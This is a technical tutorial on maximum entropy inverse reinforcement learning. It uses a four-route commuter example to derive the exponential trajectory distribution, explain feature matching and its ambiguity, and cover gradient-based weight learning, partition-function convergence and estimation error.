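# The principle of maximum entropy as a tiebreaker among reward functions that fit the same behaviour

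## Why does observed behaviour not settle the reward function?

The principle of maximum entropy is the rule that, when several probability distributions fit the known facts, we should choose the most uncertain one. Since 2007 researchers have applied it to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent does, with higher numbers for what the agent favours. Observed behaviour usually fits a great many reward functions, so choosing one requires a tiebreaker.

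In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays clear of the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could specify the weights even though they could drive competently. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, starting from a demonstration, which is easier to provide than a reward function.

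The same problem arises in economics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points to labour economists who infer workers' preferences from the job offers they accept, and to health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they weigh risk against benefit.

### The terms, and four routes to work

Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, and the agent picks an action that leads to a next state, either for certain or with some probability. For a driver, the state can be the current stretch of road and the action the choice of the next one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or path, usually written τ, is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a trip from home to work. The policy and the environment together determine the probability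 of every trajectory.

The reward function scores each step, and the return is the total reward collected along a trajectory. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Short trips that always end can do without one.)

Scoring every state separately would take far too many numbers, so researchers usually describe trajectories by features, measurable properties that the modeller chooses. The feature counts f(τ) are the totals of those properties along the trajectory. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi drivers in Pittsburgh with 22 such counts: miles of each type of road, miles in each class of speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. A reward is linear in the features if each feature has one fixed weight. The return of a trajectory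 is then θ·f(τ), where θ is the vector of weights. If a turn has weight −2 and a mile has weight −1, a trip of five miles with three turns has a return of −11.

A much smaller example shows the difficulty. A driver can reach work by four routes, each four road segments long. Route A has no turns, routes B and C have one each, and route D has two. The only feature is the number of turns, so θ is a single number. Over many trips, the driver averages 0.5 turns per trip.

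*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem formally. The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with a set of demonstrated trajectories, and must find the reward function that "best explains" them. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what "best explains" means.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

A more regular driver might use route A every day. A weight of −1, −10 or −0.001 per turn would make A the optimal route. A weight of zero also works, because every route then has a return of zero and all of them, including A, are optimal. In any environment, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour and gives no basis for predicting it.

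Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their proposed algorithms, including those that start from complete knowledge of the agent's policy. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. A thousand more mornings on route A would not rule out zero or any of the negative weights.

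Requiring the observed route to be strictly better than the others rules out a weight of zero but leaves every negative weight. How much this matters depends on how the remaining rewards differ. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some differences never change which policy is optimal. One is scale, such as a weight of −1 instead of −10. Another is potential shaping, which adds to the reward a difference of state values that cancels along a trajectory. Someone who only wants to imitate the driver can ignore these differences. But many rewards that fit the demonstrations make different behaviour optimal, sometimes only in states the demonstrator never visited, and a road planner may care about exactly those states. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice models, that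 a reward which reproduces today's traffic may still predict poorly what drivers will do after a toll or a road closure.

The definition of "optimal" lets in the zero reward, but dropping the assumption of a perfect demonstrator does not solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops it and still permits a reward that is constant across all states and actions. Such a reward cannot distinguish what the demonstrators did from anything worse.

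### Matching the averages

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by looking for a policy that would do as well as the demonstrator whatever the true reward weights were, rather than trying to find those weights. They required the policy's expected feature counts to equal the demonstrated averages, a condition called feature matching.

The reason it works takes one line. Let q be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and p the model's, and suppose that both have the same expected feature counts. Then for every θ,

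Σ p(τ) θ·f(τ) = θ·Σ p(τ) f(τ) = θ·Σ q(τ) f(τ) = Σ q(τ) θ·f(τ).

The left end is the model's expected return and the right end is the demonstrator's. The weights are the same for every trajectory, so they come outside the sum, and the middle step follows from feature matching. Whatever the driver's true weight on turns, a model that also averages 0.5 turns has the same expected return as the driver. Abbeel and Ng show that if the two vectors of averages are only within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one, the expected returns still differ by at most ε. They acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward, because the guarantee depends only on the match.

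A learner that matches the expert on its features can still earn little reward if those features are the wrong ones. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a row of five cells in which the reward rises evenly from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The expert heads right and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner's only feature records visits to the middle cell. A policy that heads left and moves back and forth between the two worst cells visits the middle just as often on average, so it matches the expert on that feature while collecting as little reward as possible.

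Even if the feature list is complete, there is a second ambiguity, separate from the one about rewards. The distribution p enters the algebra only through its feature averages, and there are usually many distributions over trajectories with the same averages. Knowing the true weights would not help to choose between them, because they all have the same expected return under every θ. Something other than a reward that is linear in the features has to break the tie.

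### When the driver is imperfect

The ambiguity can be mild when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. The driver who always takes route A averages zero turns, and only one distribution over the four routes has that average. The driver who averages 0.5 turns is harder to model. If the weight on turns is negative, the optimal policy is always to take A, which averages zero turns, and if it is positive, the optimal policy is always to take D, which averages two. Only a weight of zero makes this driver's behaviour optimal, and it makes every other behaviour optimal too.

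The same geometry holds with more features. Haug and colleagues show that a policy optimal for a nonzero linear reward has averages on the boundary of the set of achievable averages. In the four-route example, that set runs from 0 to 2, and 0.5 lies inside it. Real demonstrations often land inside too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), attribute this either to the agent's imperfection or to reward factors the learner does not observe. Our driver may sometimes miss a junction, or stop some mornings at a bakery on route B that the feature list leaves out.

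To match averages like these, a learner has to mix policies. Abbeel and Ng do this with a biased coin, which the agent tosses once at the start of a trajectory to choose the policy it will follow to the end. The averages then mix in the same proportions as the policies. Using A on three quarters of trips and D on one quarter gives ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 0.5 turns. This matches, although it oddly implies that the commuter dislikes turns on some trips and seeks them out on others. Using A and B half the time each also matches, since ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

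| Route | Turns | Half A, half B | Three quarters A, one quarter D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average turns | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the evidence is the average number of turns, it supports both equally, and they are only two of many possibilities. The four probabilities must add up to one and give the right average, which leaves two of them free to vary. Route A must take between half and three quarters of the trips, and D no more than a quarter, but any set of probabilities that meets the two conditions fits the evidence equally well.

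Yet the choice between the distributions affects practical decisions, such as whether to close a road used only by route D. The closure would disrupt no trips under the first distribution but force a detour on every fourth trip under the second. Each distribution also contains a preference that nobody observed. The first sends half of all trips along B and none along C, although B and C have the same number of turns. The second never uses a route with one turn but regularly uses the route with two.

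Counting how often the driver takes each route would be sensible with four routes and a full log of trips, but it fails on a real map. The Pittsburgh network in the 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues had more than 300,000 road segments, while the taxi data came to about 13,000 trips, of which they discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the trip, so nearly all of them never appear in the log, and raw frequencies would give every unseen path a probability of zero. A log of this size is enough to estimate a few feature averages reasonably well, but those averages do not determine the distribution over paths.

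### Measuring how uncertain a distribution is

The first candidate distribution leaves more uncertainty than the second about what the driver will do, a difference that has nothing to do with turns. Someone who guesses "route A" every morning will be right half the time under the first distribution and three times in four under the second.

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, makes this exact. For a distribution p over trajectories it is

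H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ),

where a trajectory with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p(τ) is small for a path that was very likely and large for one that was a surprise, and entropy is its average over the paths that p produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A driver who always takes the same route has an entropy of zero. One who picks among all four with equal probability has log 4, or about 1.386 nats, the most that four routes allow.

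Splitting trips evenly between A and B gives an entropy of −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2, or 0.693 nats. Taking A for three quarters of trips and D for one quarter gives −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25), or 0.562 nats. The first distribution is more uncertain, but it is not the most uncertain one that averages 0.5 turns. Moving some of B's trips to C, which has the same number of turns, raises the entropy without changing the average.

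In the extended abstract *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proposed breaking the tie by choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature averages. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues published a full paper under the same title that turned the proposal into a working method, which obtains the reward weights from the chosen distribution.

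## How does maximum entropy choose one distribution over trajectories?

Edwin Jaynes introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957, fifty years before its first use in IRL. He was working on statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, his 1957 paper showed that the entropy of thermodynamics and Shannon's entropy follow from the same logic. A physicist who knows only the average energy of a gas and a learner who knows only a driver's average number of turns must each choose among many distributions that fit the average.

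Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, restricted the principle to testable information, meaning statements precise enough that we can check any proposed distribution against them. For example, "the driver averages 0.5 turns per trip" is testable, but "the driver seems to dislike turning" is too vague to check.

In one of Jaynes's examples, an impurity atom may sit at any of n evenly spaced sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments show that cos(kx), where x is the atom's position, averages 0.3. Many distributions over the sites have that average. The one with the highest entropy gives each site a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)). The driver's problem has the same form, with routes in place of sites and turns in place of the cosine.

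### Shifting trips between routes

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, so that a left turn at a given junction always leads onto the same street, and that all trips start at the same place. The driver's choices then determine the trajectory completely, and some policy can produce any distribution over trajectories we like, provided that it may take account of the road already travelled. (Random outcomes remove this freedom and need a different treatment.) The task is to find the probabilities p(τ) that maximise

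H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to

Σ p(τ) = 1 and Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄,

where f̄ stands for the demonstrated feature averages. For our driver, f̄ is 0.5 turns.

With only four routes, we can look for the maximum entropy by moving trips from one route to another. If half the trips use A and half use B, moving half of B's trips to C keeps the average the same and raises the entropy from 0.693 to 1.040 nats. Once B and C have equal shares, moving more trips between them lowers the entropy.

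Another kind of shift also preserves the average. We can take one trip from B and one from C, with two turns between them, and replace them with one trip on A and one on D, which also have two turns between them. Adding a tiny amount of probability to a route changes the entropy at the rate −log p − 1, so this exchange stops being worthwhile when

log p(A) + log p(D) = log p(B) + log p(C).

Together with p(B) = p(C), this means that the first and second turns change a route's log probability by the same amount, so each turn multiplies its probability by a fixed factor.

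### The derivation

A real road network has far too many paths for us to consider such exchanges one by one. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising a quantity under constraints, handle them all together. The method adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient, its multiplier, and looks for the point where the combined expression stops changing. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the steps for a more general problem that allows random outcomes. With certain outcomes and a fixed starting point, the expression is

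L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + μ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

The vector θ holds one multiplier for each feature, and μ is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single trajectory and setting the result to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0,

which rearranges to

p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) × exp(μ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it has to equal 1/Z(θ), where

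Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

The maximum entropy distribution is therefore

p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The sum Z(θ) is the partition function. Statisticians call a set of distributions with this form an exponential family. We find θ, the remaining unknown, by requiring the model's feature averages to equal f̄. Jaynes gives each average as the derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to the matching component of θ.

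The derivation needs no separate constraint to keep probabilities positive, because an exponential is always positive. Intuitively, the rate at which entropy increases with p, −log p − 1, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so moving a little probability from well-used paths to an unused one increases the total entropy. The maximum entropy distribution therefore gives a path zero probability only if the constraints require it.

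### Why there is only one

A zero derivative marks the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the corresponding average of their entropies. This holds because entropy is a sum of terms of the form −p log p, and the second derivative of each term is −1/p, which is negative for every positive p.

Suppose two different distributions both matched the demonstrated averages and tied for the highest entropy. An equal mixture of the two would also match those averages, because the constraints are linear. Entropy is strictly concave, so the mixture would have more entropy than either distribution, which contradicts the assumption that they had the most. So at most one matching distribution can have the highest entropy.

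The two candidates from the driver's example have entropies of 0.693 and 0.562 nats. Mixing them equally puts 0.625 of the trips on A, 0.25 on B, none on C and 0.125 on D. The mixture still averages 0.5 turns, but its entropy is higher, at 0.900 nats.

We can also calculate exactly how far any rival falls short. Let q be another distribution with the demonstrated averages. The exponential form gives log p(τ) = θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ), and since q and p have the same feature averages,

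−Σ q(τ) log p(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̄ = H(p).

Subtracting H(q) from both ends leaves

H(p) − H(q) = Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/p(τ)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so any distribution that has the exponential form and matches the averages is the unique maximum.

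The proof shows that the distribution is unique, but the weights may not be. All four of the driver's routes are four segments long. If we add the number of segments as a second feature with weight c, every route's return changes by 4c. Z(θ) changes by the same factor as every numerator, so the probabilities stay the same whatever the value of c. The weights are unique only if no feature is redundant in this way, although Snoswell and colleagues write that matching the features leads to a unique set of reward parameters.

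### Solving the four-route example

Let x = exp(θ), the factor by which each turn multiplies a route's probability. Before division by Z, route A has weight 1, routes B and C have weight x each, and route D has weight x². Therefore

Z = 1 + 2x + x² = (1 + x)².

The average number of turns is

(0 × 1 + 1 × 2x + 2 × x²) / (1 + x)² = 2x / (1 + x).

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives x = 1/3, so θ = log(1/3) = −1.099 and Z = 16/9. Dividing each route's weight by Z gives the probabilities in the last column below.

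| Route | Turns | Half A, half B | Three quarters A, one quarter D | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 9/16 = 0.5625 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 3/16 = 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 = 0.1875 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| Average turns | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.693 | 0.562 | 1.125 |

The new distribution treats B and C alike and gives every route some probability. If the city closed a road used only by route D, one trip in sixteen would need a detour under the new distribution, compared with none under the first candidate and one in four under the second.

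A guess can be more likely to succeed under a distribution with higher entropy, because entropy depends on all the probabilities, not just the largest. Guessing route A each morning would succeed 56% of the time under the higher-entropy distribution, up from 50% under the half-and-half split between A and B.

The same probabilities would arise if the driver twice reached a place where turning was optional and turned each time with probability ¼, independently of the other time. For instance, the probability of not turning at either is ¾ × ¾ = 9/16. The two turns are independent in the model even though this was not assumed, because the average contained no information about a connection between them and any connection would have lowered the entropy.

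The model is still not a good guide to what the driver will do tomorrow. Jaynes warned that the principle reliably predicts only quantities for which the resulting distribution has a sharp peak. Here, the number of turns on a single trip has a standard deviation of 0.61, which is larger than its mean.

### From multipliers to reward weights

So far, θ is only a device for enforcing a constraint, and it involves no assumption about what the driver wants. It measures how much the highest possible entropy changes as the constraint changes. If the average were allowed to rise from 0.50 to 0.51 turns, the highest possible entropy would rise by about 0.011 nats, or 1.099 × 0.01.

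The connection to reward comes from the exponent. θ·f(τ) is also the formula for the return of a trajectory when θ is a vector of reward weights. If we read it that way, the distribution describes a driver who favours routes with higher returns but does not always choose the best one. The expression L supports the same reading. With θ held fixed, its constant terms make no difference to the choice of p, and the part that remains to be maximised is

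H(p) + Σ p(τ) θ·f(τ),

which is entropy plus expected return. The maximum entropy distribution is therefore also the best behaviour for an agent that wants a high return and receives a bonus for being unpredictable. In the example, the expected return is −0.549 and the entropy is 1.125, for a total of 0.575 after rounding. Always taking A would give zero for both.

Value iteration, a standard way of finding an optimal policy, works backwards from the end of the task and gives each state the value of its best available action. Gleave and Toyer show that the maximum entropy policy follows nearly the same recursion, except that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the ordinary one. When outcomes are certain and the start is fixed, the soft value of the starting state equals log Z(θ). The four routes have returns of 0, −1.099, −1.099 and −2.197, so their ordinary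 maximum is 0 and their soft maximum is log(16/9), or 0.575.

Because of this resemblance, Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat)" justified to interpret θ as reward weights. The qualification is needed because a driver with a weight of −1.099 who cared only about the return would take A every day and average no turns. The weight reproduces the observed average only when combined with the entropy bonus. Real drivers may have no such bonus and may make mistakes in some other pattern.

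If we accept the exponential model, it removes the ambiguity in the earlier example, where weights of −1, −10 and −0.001 all made route A optimal. Under the model, these weights predict averages of 0.538, 0.00009 and 0.9995 turns, respectively. A weight of zero, which made every behaviour optimal, predicts that the driver uses all four routes equally often and averages one turn. Only a weight of −1.099 predicts an average of 0.5 turns.

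The formula also appears in the literature with the opposite sign. Ziebart and colleagues' 2007 abstract makes the probability proportional to exp(−w·f), so the weights w are costs and each turn adds 1.099 to our driver's total. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, is more confusing because it describes the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the formula it gives, like the one derived here, is a distribution over trajectories with a single vector of weights.

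### What the exponential form implies

Dividing the probability of one trajectory by that of another cancels the partition function:

p(τ₁) / p(τ₂) = exp(θ·f(τ₁) − θ·f(τ₂)).

Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, and each additional unit of return multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.718. For our driver, each turn lowers the return by 1.099 and so divides the probability by three.

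The ratio of two trajectories' probabilities depends only on those two trajectories. If roadworks closed route C and the weight on turns stayed the same, routes A, B and D would keep their proportions of 9 to 3 to 1, so their probabilities would be 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

The most probable trajectory is always the one with the highest return. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which applies IRL to route recommendation on a road network with 200 million states, notes that this lets the system compute the learned rewards for every road link in advance and then answer each request for directions with a fast search for the highest-reward path.

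Even the most probable trajectory can have a low probability if there are many alternatives. If the weight on turns were −0.5, route A would still be the most likely route, but routes B and C would each have 0.607 times its probability, so together they would be more likely than A. On a city map, thousands of mediocre paths can have a higher combined probability than the best one.

### When the driver never turns

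The four-route calculation has no solution for a driver who takes route A every day. The average number of turns is then zero, and 2x/(1 + x) equals zero only if x = 0, which no finite θ produces. A weight of −5 predicts an average of 0.013 turns and a weight of −10 predicts 0.00009, so an algorithm that adjusts the weight to match the average would keep lowering it forever.

The maximum entropy distribution still exists in this case, because "always A" is the only candidate. But it gives three routes a probability of exactly zero, which the exponential form can approach but never reach.

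With more features, the method also fails to find finite weights whenever the demonstrated averages lie on the boundary of the achievable set. According to Haug and colleagues, the averages of every policy that is optimal for a nonzero linear reward lie on that boundary. So the method fails to find them for a flawless demonstrator whose reward makes some routes strictly better than others.

Limited data can cause the same failure with an imperfect demonstrator. If a taxi log contains no sharp left turns, the weight on sharp lefts goes to minus infinity and the model gives them zero probability. A common remedy is to match the observed averages only approximately. Suppose we accept any average up to 0.05 turns for the driver who was never seen to turn. The most uncertain distribution in that range averages exactly 0.05 turns, which gives x = 1/39 and a finite weight of −3.66. Ziebart and colleagues,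 citing a result by Dudík and Schapire, note that allowing error in the averages has the same effect as penalising large weights.

### Road networks with loops

The four-route example has a short list of trajectories. On a real map, a driver can circle the block any number of times before arriving, so the list is endless and Z(θ) is an infinite sum, which may not have a finite value.

Giving every road segment a negative reward may not prevent this, because longer trips are individually less probable but there are more of them. Suppose that at every junction one road leads to the destination and two lead on to similar junctions. There is one path of one segment, two paths of two segments, four of three, and so on. If each segment has a reward of −c, each added segment doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c), so the combined weight of all paths of a given length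 changes by a factor of 2exp(−c).

With a cost of 1, the factor is 0.736 and the sum converges. With a cost of 0.5, the factor is 1.213, so the total weight of paths grows with their length and Z is infinite. The model works only if the cost exceeds log 2, or 0.693.

The appendix to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the general condition, which uses a matrix of the exponentiated rewards of all the links between non-destination states. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which the total weight eventually changes with each extra step, and it corresponds to 2exp(−c) in the example. The method works if this eigenvalue is below one, but if it is above one, the resulting policy never reaches the destination. The reward weights that satisfy the condition form a convex set, so any weighted average of two weight vectors that satisfy it also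 satisfies it.

Ziebart and colleagues note that Z always converges if trips have a maximum length or the model discounts later rewards. For trips of unlimited length, they argue that Z converges at the weights that maximise entropy, provided the demonstrations end after finitely many steps. This makes sense, since every finite trip would have zero probability if Z were infinite. But it assumes that some choice of weights makes Z finite. If turns were the only feature and the map included a ring road that drivers could circle without turning, extra laps would carry no penalty, and Z would be infinite whatever the weight on turns. A fixed penalty for each road segment can prevent this if it is large enough. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues had such a penalty, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving, although they say it was meant to penalise routes made up of many short roads.

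Limiting trip length guarantees a finite Z, but the limit can also affect the predictions. In the branching example with a cost of 0.5, a maximum of ten segments would give ten-segment trips about 21% of the probability and one-segment trips less than 4%. Raising the maximum would shift probability towards even longer trips.

For their driving experiments, Ziebart and colleagues instead restricted the model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which made it faster and excluded most loops. The Google Maps paper rejects a similar design, in which the model would choose among about five suggested routes, because the route the driver took was often missing from the list.

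A finite Z can still be hard to calculate because it has a term for every possible path. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes calculating Z as the method's main computational challenge in large or continuous domains. Much of the work on learning the weights from data consists of ways to compute or estimate Z.

### Related models in physics and statistics

The formula is much older than IRL. In statistical mechanics, the Gibbs distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is larger at lower temperatures. It comes from the same derivation with average energy as the constraint, so a trajectory's return corresponds to negative energy. Jaynes also extended the principle from the states of a physical system to its whole histories, an approach physicists call maximum caliber. It maximizes the entropy of a distribution over paths,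 as in the driver's problem. In machine learning, the closest relative is the conditional random field, which labels the items in a sequence, such as the parts of speech in a sentence, and scores each complete labelling with an exponential formula. Ziebart and colleagues present their model as an extension of the conditional random field to planning. Both models compare complete sequences, which affects the probabilities even in a simple network. Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three paths with equal rewards connect two points, and two of the paths share their first step. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities separately at each junction gives one half to the path with its own first step and one quarter to each of the others.

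## How are the reward weights learned from demonstrations?

With four routes and one feature, we could solve for the weight by hand. The Pittsburgh taxi model has 22 features and paths across a whole city, so a program has to search for the weights, and it needs a score to compare them. Statisticians usually score a model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data. The weights with the highest likelihood are the same ones that satisfy the maximum entropy principle.

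### Likelihood and entropy lead to the same weights

Suppose we assume from the start that the driver's trips follow the exponential form p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) for some unknown θ. The log loss of a trip is −log p(τ), the same measure of surprise that entropy averages. Averaged over the demonstrated trips, it comes to

log Z(θ) − θ·f̄,

where f̄ again stands for the demonstrated feature averages. The weights that minimise this average are the ones that maximise the likelihood.

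To connect it with entropy, take any distribution q with the demonstrated averages. Then for every θ,

log Z(θ) − θ·f̄ = −Σ q(τ) log p(τ) = H(q) + Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/p(τ)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is never negative. So the log loss at any θ is at least as high as the entropy of any matching distribution. The two are equal only when q and p are both the maximum entropy distribution. Mathematicians call maximizing the entropy and minimizing the log loss dual problems, since the highest entropy equals the lowest log loss. For our driver, both are 1.125 nats.

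*Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) states the duality in a form that also covers the driver who never turns. It extends the exponential family to include the limits that its members approach, such as "always A". The maximum entropy distribution is then always the member of the extended family that makes the demonstrations most likely.

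The log loss depends on the demonstrations only through f̄. For example, a log of 16 trips with eight on route A and eight on B averages 0.5 turns per trip, and so does one with twelve on A and four on D. Both logs lead to a weight of −1.099, and the fitted model has a log loss of 1.125 nats per trip on each. We therefore can't tell from the likelihood within this family that the two drivers behave differently.

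### The gradient

A program can find the weights by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. That direction is the gradient. A small change in the weight θⱼ changes log Z(θ) at the rate

Σ fⱼ(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

which is the model's expected count of feature j. The gradient of the average log likelihood is therefore

f̄ − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrated averages minus the expected ones. If the model turns more often than the driver does, the weight on turns goes down. The search stops when the two agree, which is feature matching again.

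When the weight starts at zero, the model predicts an average of one turn per trip, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If we add the whole gradient to the weight at each step, the search proceeds as follows.

| Weight on turns | Expected turns | Gradient | Log loss per trip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 1.386 |
| −0.500 | 0.755 | −0.255 | 1.198 |
| −0.755 | 0.639 | −0.139 | 1.148 |
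| −0.895 | 0.580 | −0.080 | 1.133 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −1.099 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.125 |

The search for the weights cannot get stuck at a poor solution, because the average log likelihood has no second peak. Its second derivative is minus the variance of the number of turns, and a variance cannot be negative. With several features, the matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which rules out a second peak in the same way.

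The steps shrink as the search approaches the solution, and near the end each one removes only about three eighths of the remaining distance. Dividing the gradient by the variance speeds up the search. At a weight of zero the variance is 0.5, so the first step takes the weight to −1 and the second to −1.096. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature, here the variance, from successive gradients.

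### Expected counts without a list of paths

Each step requires the model's expected feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues calculate them without listing every path by using the overlap between paths. The possible continuations from a junction are the same however it was reached, so a program can total their weights once and reuse the result.

Suppose our four routes come from two junctions in a row. At each junction, the driver can go straight or turn, and the roads rejoin before the second junction. In the second row of the table, the reward weight is −0.5, so each turn multiplies a path's weight by exp(−0.5), or about 0.607, and going straight leaves it unchanged.

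The backward pass starts at the destination, which has a partition value of 1. The second junction has a value of 1 + 0.607 = 1.607, the combined weight of the two ways to finish from there. The value of the first junction is 1 × 1.607 + 0.607 × 1.607 = 2.581. This is Z(θ), computed without listing the four routes.

The next step is to compute the local action probabilities, which are each action's share of the partition value at its junction. The probability of turning is 0.607/1.607, or 0.378, at both junctions.

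The forward pass then splits one trip from the start across the network's routes in these proportions and calculates the expected number of visits to each place. Every trip passes both junctions, so the expected number of turns is 0.378 + 0.378. The table shows 0.755 rather than 0.756 because 0.378 is a rounded figure.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. Twenty junctions of this kind would give more than a million routes, but the backward pass would need only twenty small sums. On the Pittsburgh network, each round of the backward pass goes through about 900,000 possible moves from one road segment to another. Because trips can include loops, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the visits by running both passes for a large fixed number of steps.

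Snoswell and colleagues found that this procedure does not give exact visit probabilities in general, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They also found that most public implementations had copied the procedure. The procedure uses the same action probabilities at every step, but if trips have a maximum length, the right probabilities depend on how many steps remain, because a path about to reach the limit has no room for a detour.

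For each state and step, their replacement computes the total weight of all partial paths that arrive there and the total weight of all ways to continue. Multiplying the two and dividing by Z gives the exact probability of being in that state at that step. When trips differ in length, the basic version needs separate continuation totals for every possible length, so its running time grows with the square of the longest trip's length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding a dummy state with no reward, where trips that finish early stay until the longest one ends. All trips then have the same length, and the running time grows only in proportion to that length.

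In the paper's experiments, the exact gradients produced better reward estimates. But the paper acknowledges that approximate algorithms often predict new behaviour well enough, so using exact gradients matters most to someone who wants to interpret the weights.

### How far off can the weights be?

Even an exact calculation of the weights relies on an average over a limited number of trips. Suppose the log contains 16 independent trips and the driver follows the maximum entropy distribution. On each trip, the driver has two independent chances to turn and takes each with probability ¼, so the variance of the number of turns is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375. The standard error of the average is √(0.375/16), or about 0.153 turns.

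To turn this into an error in θ, we need to know how strongly the weight responds to the average. The model's expected number of turns changes with θ at a rate equal to the variance. An error of 0.153 in the average therefore moves the weight by about 0.153/0.375, which gives a standard error of

1/√(16 × 0.375) = 0.41.

A rough 95% interval for the weight runs from −1.90 to −0.30. The driver would take route A on 76% of trips at −1.90 and on 33% at −0.30. Sixteen trips are enough to show that this driver dislikes turns, but not to estimate precisely how much. Halving the error takes four times as many trips.

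The calculation is too simple if the exponential model is wrong, because the spread of the average then depends on the driver's actual habits, while how the weight responds to that average still depends on the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the general formula from classical statistics, which treats the two separately. A driver who in the long run splits trips evenly between A and B has a variance of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.33. One who takes A for three quarters of trips and D for the rest has a variance of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.58. In both cases the estimated weight is centred on −1.099, the value for the best-fitting exponential model, so the standard error measures precision around that value whether or not the model is true.

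Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare maximum likelihood with another common way of setting up the problem, called min-max IRL. It looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible total of return and entropy. In the notation used here, that is

min over θ of [ max over p of (H(p) + Σ p(τ) θ·f(τ)) − θ·f̄ ].

When outcomes are certain, the inner maximum is log Z(θ), so the expression is the average log loss and the two methods are identical. When outcomes are random, the methods agree if the data are unlimited. With finite data they can differ, because the random outcomes do not average out exactly. Every local minimum of the min-max problem is still a global minimum, while the likelihood may have several local maxima.

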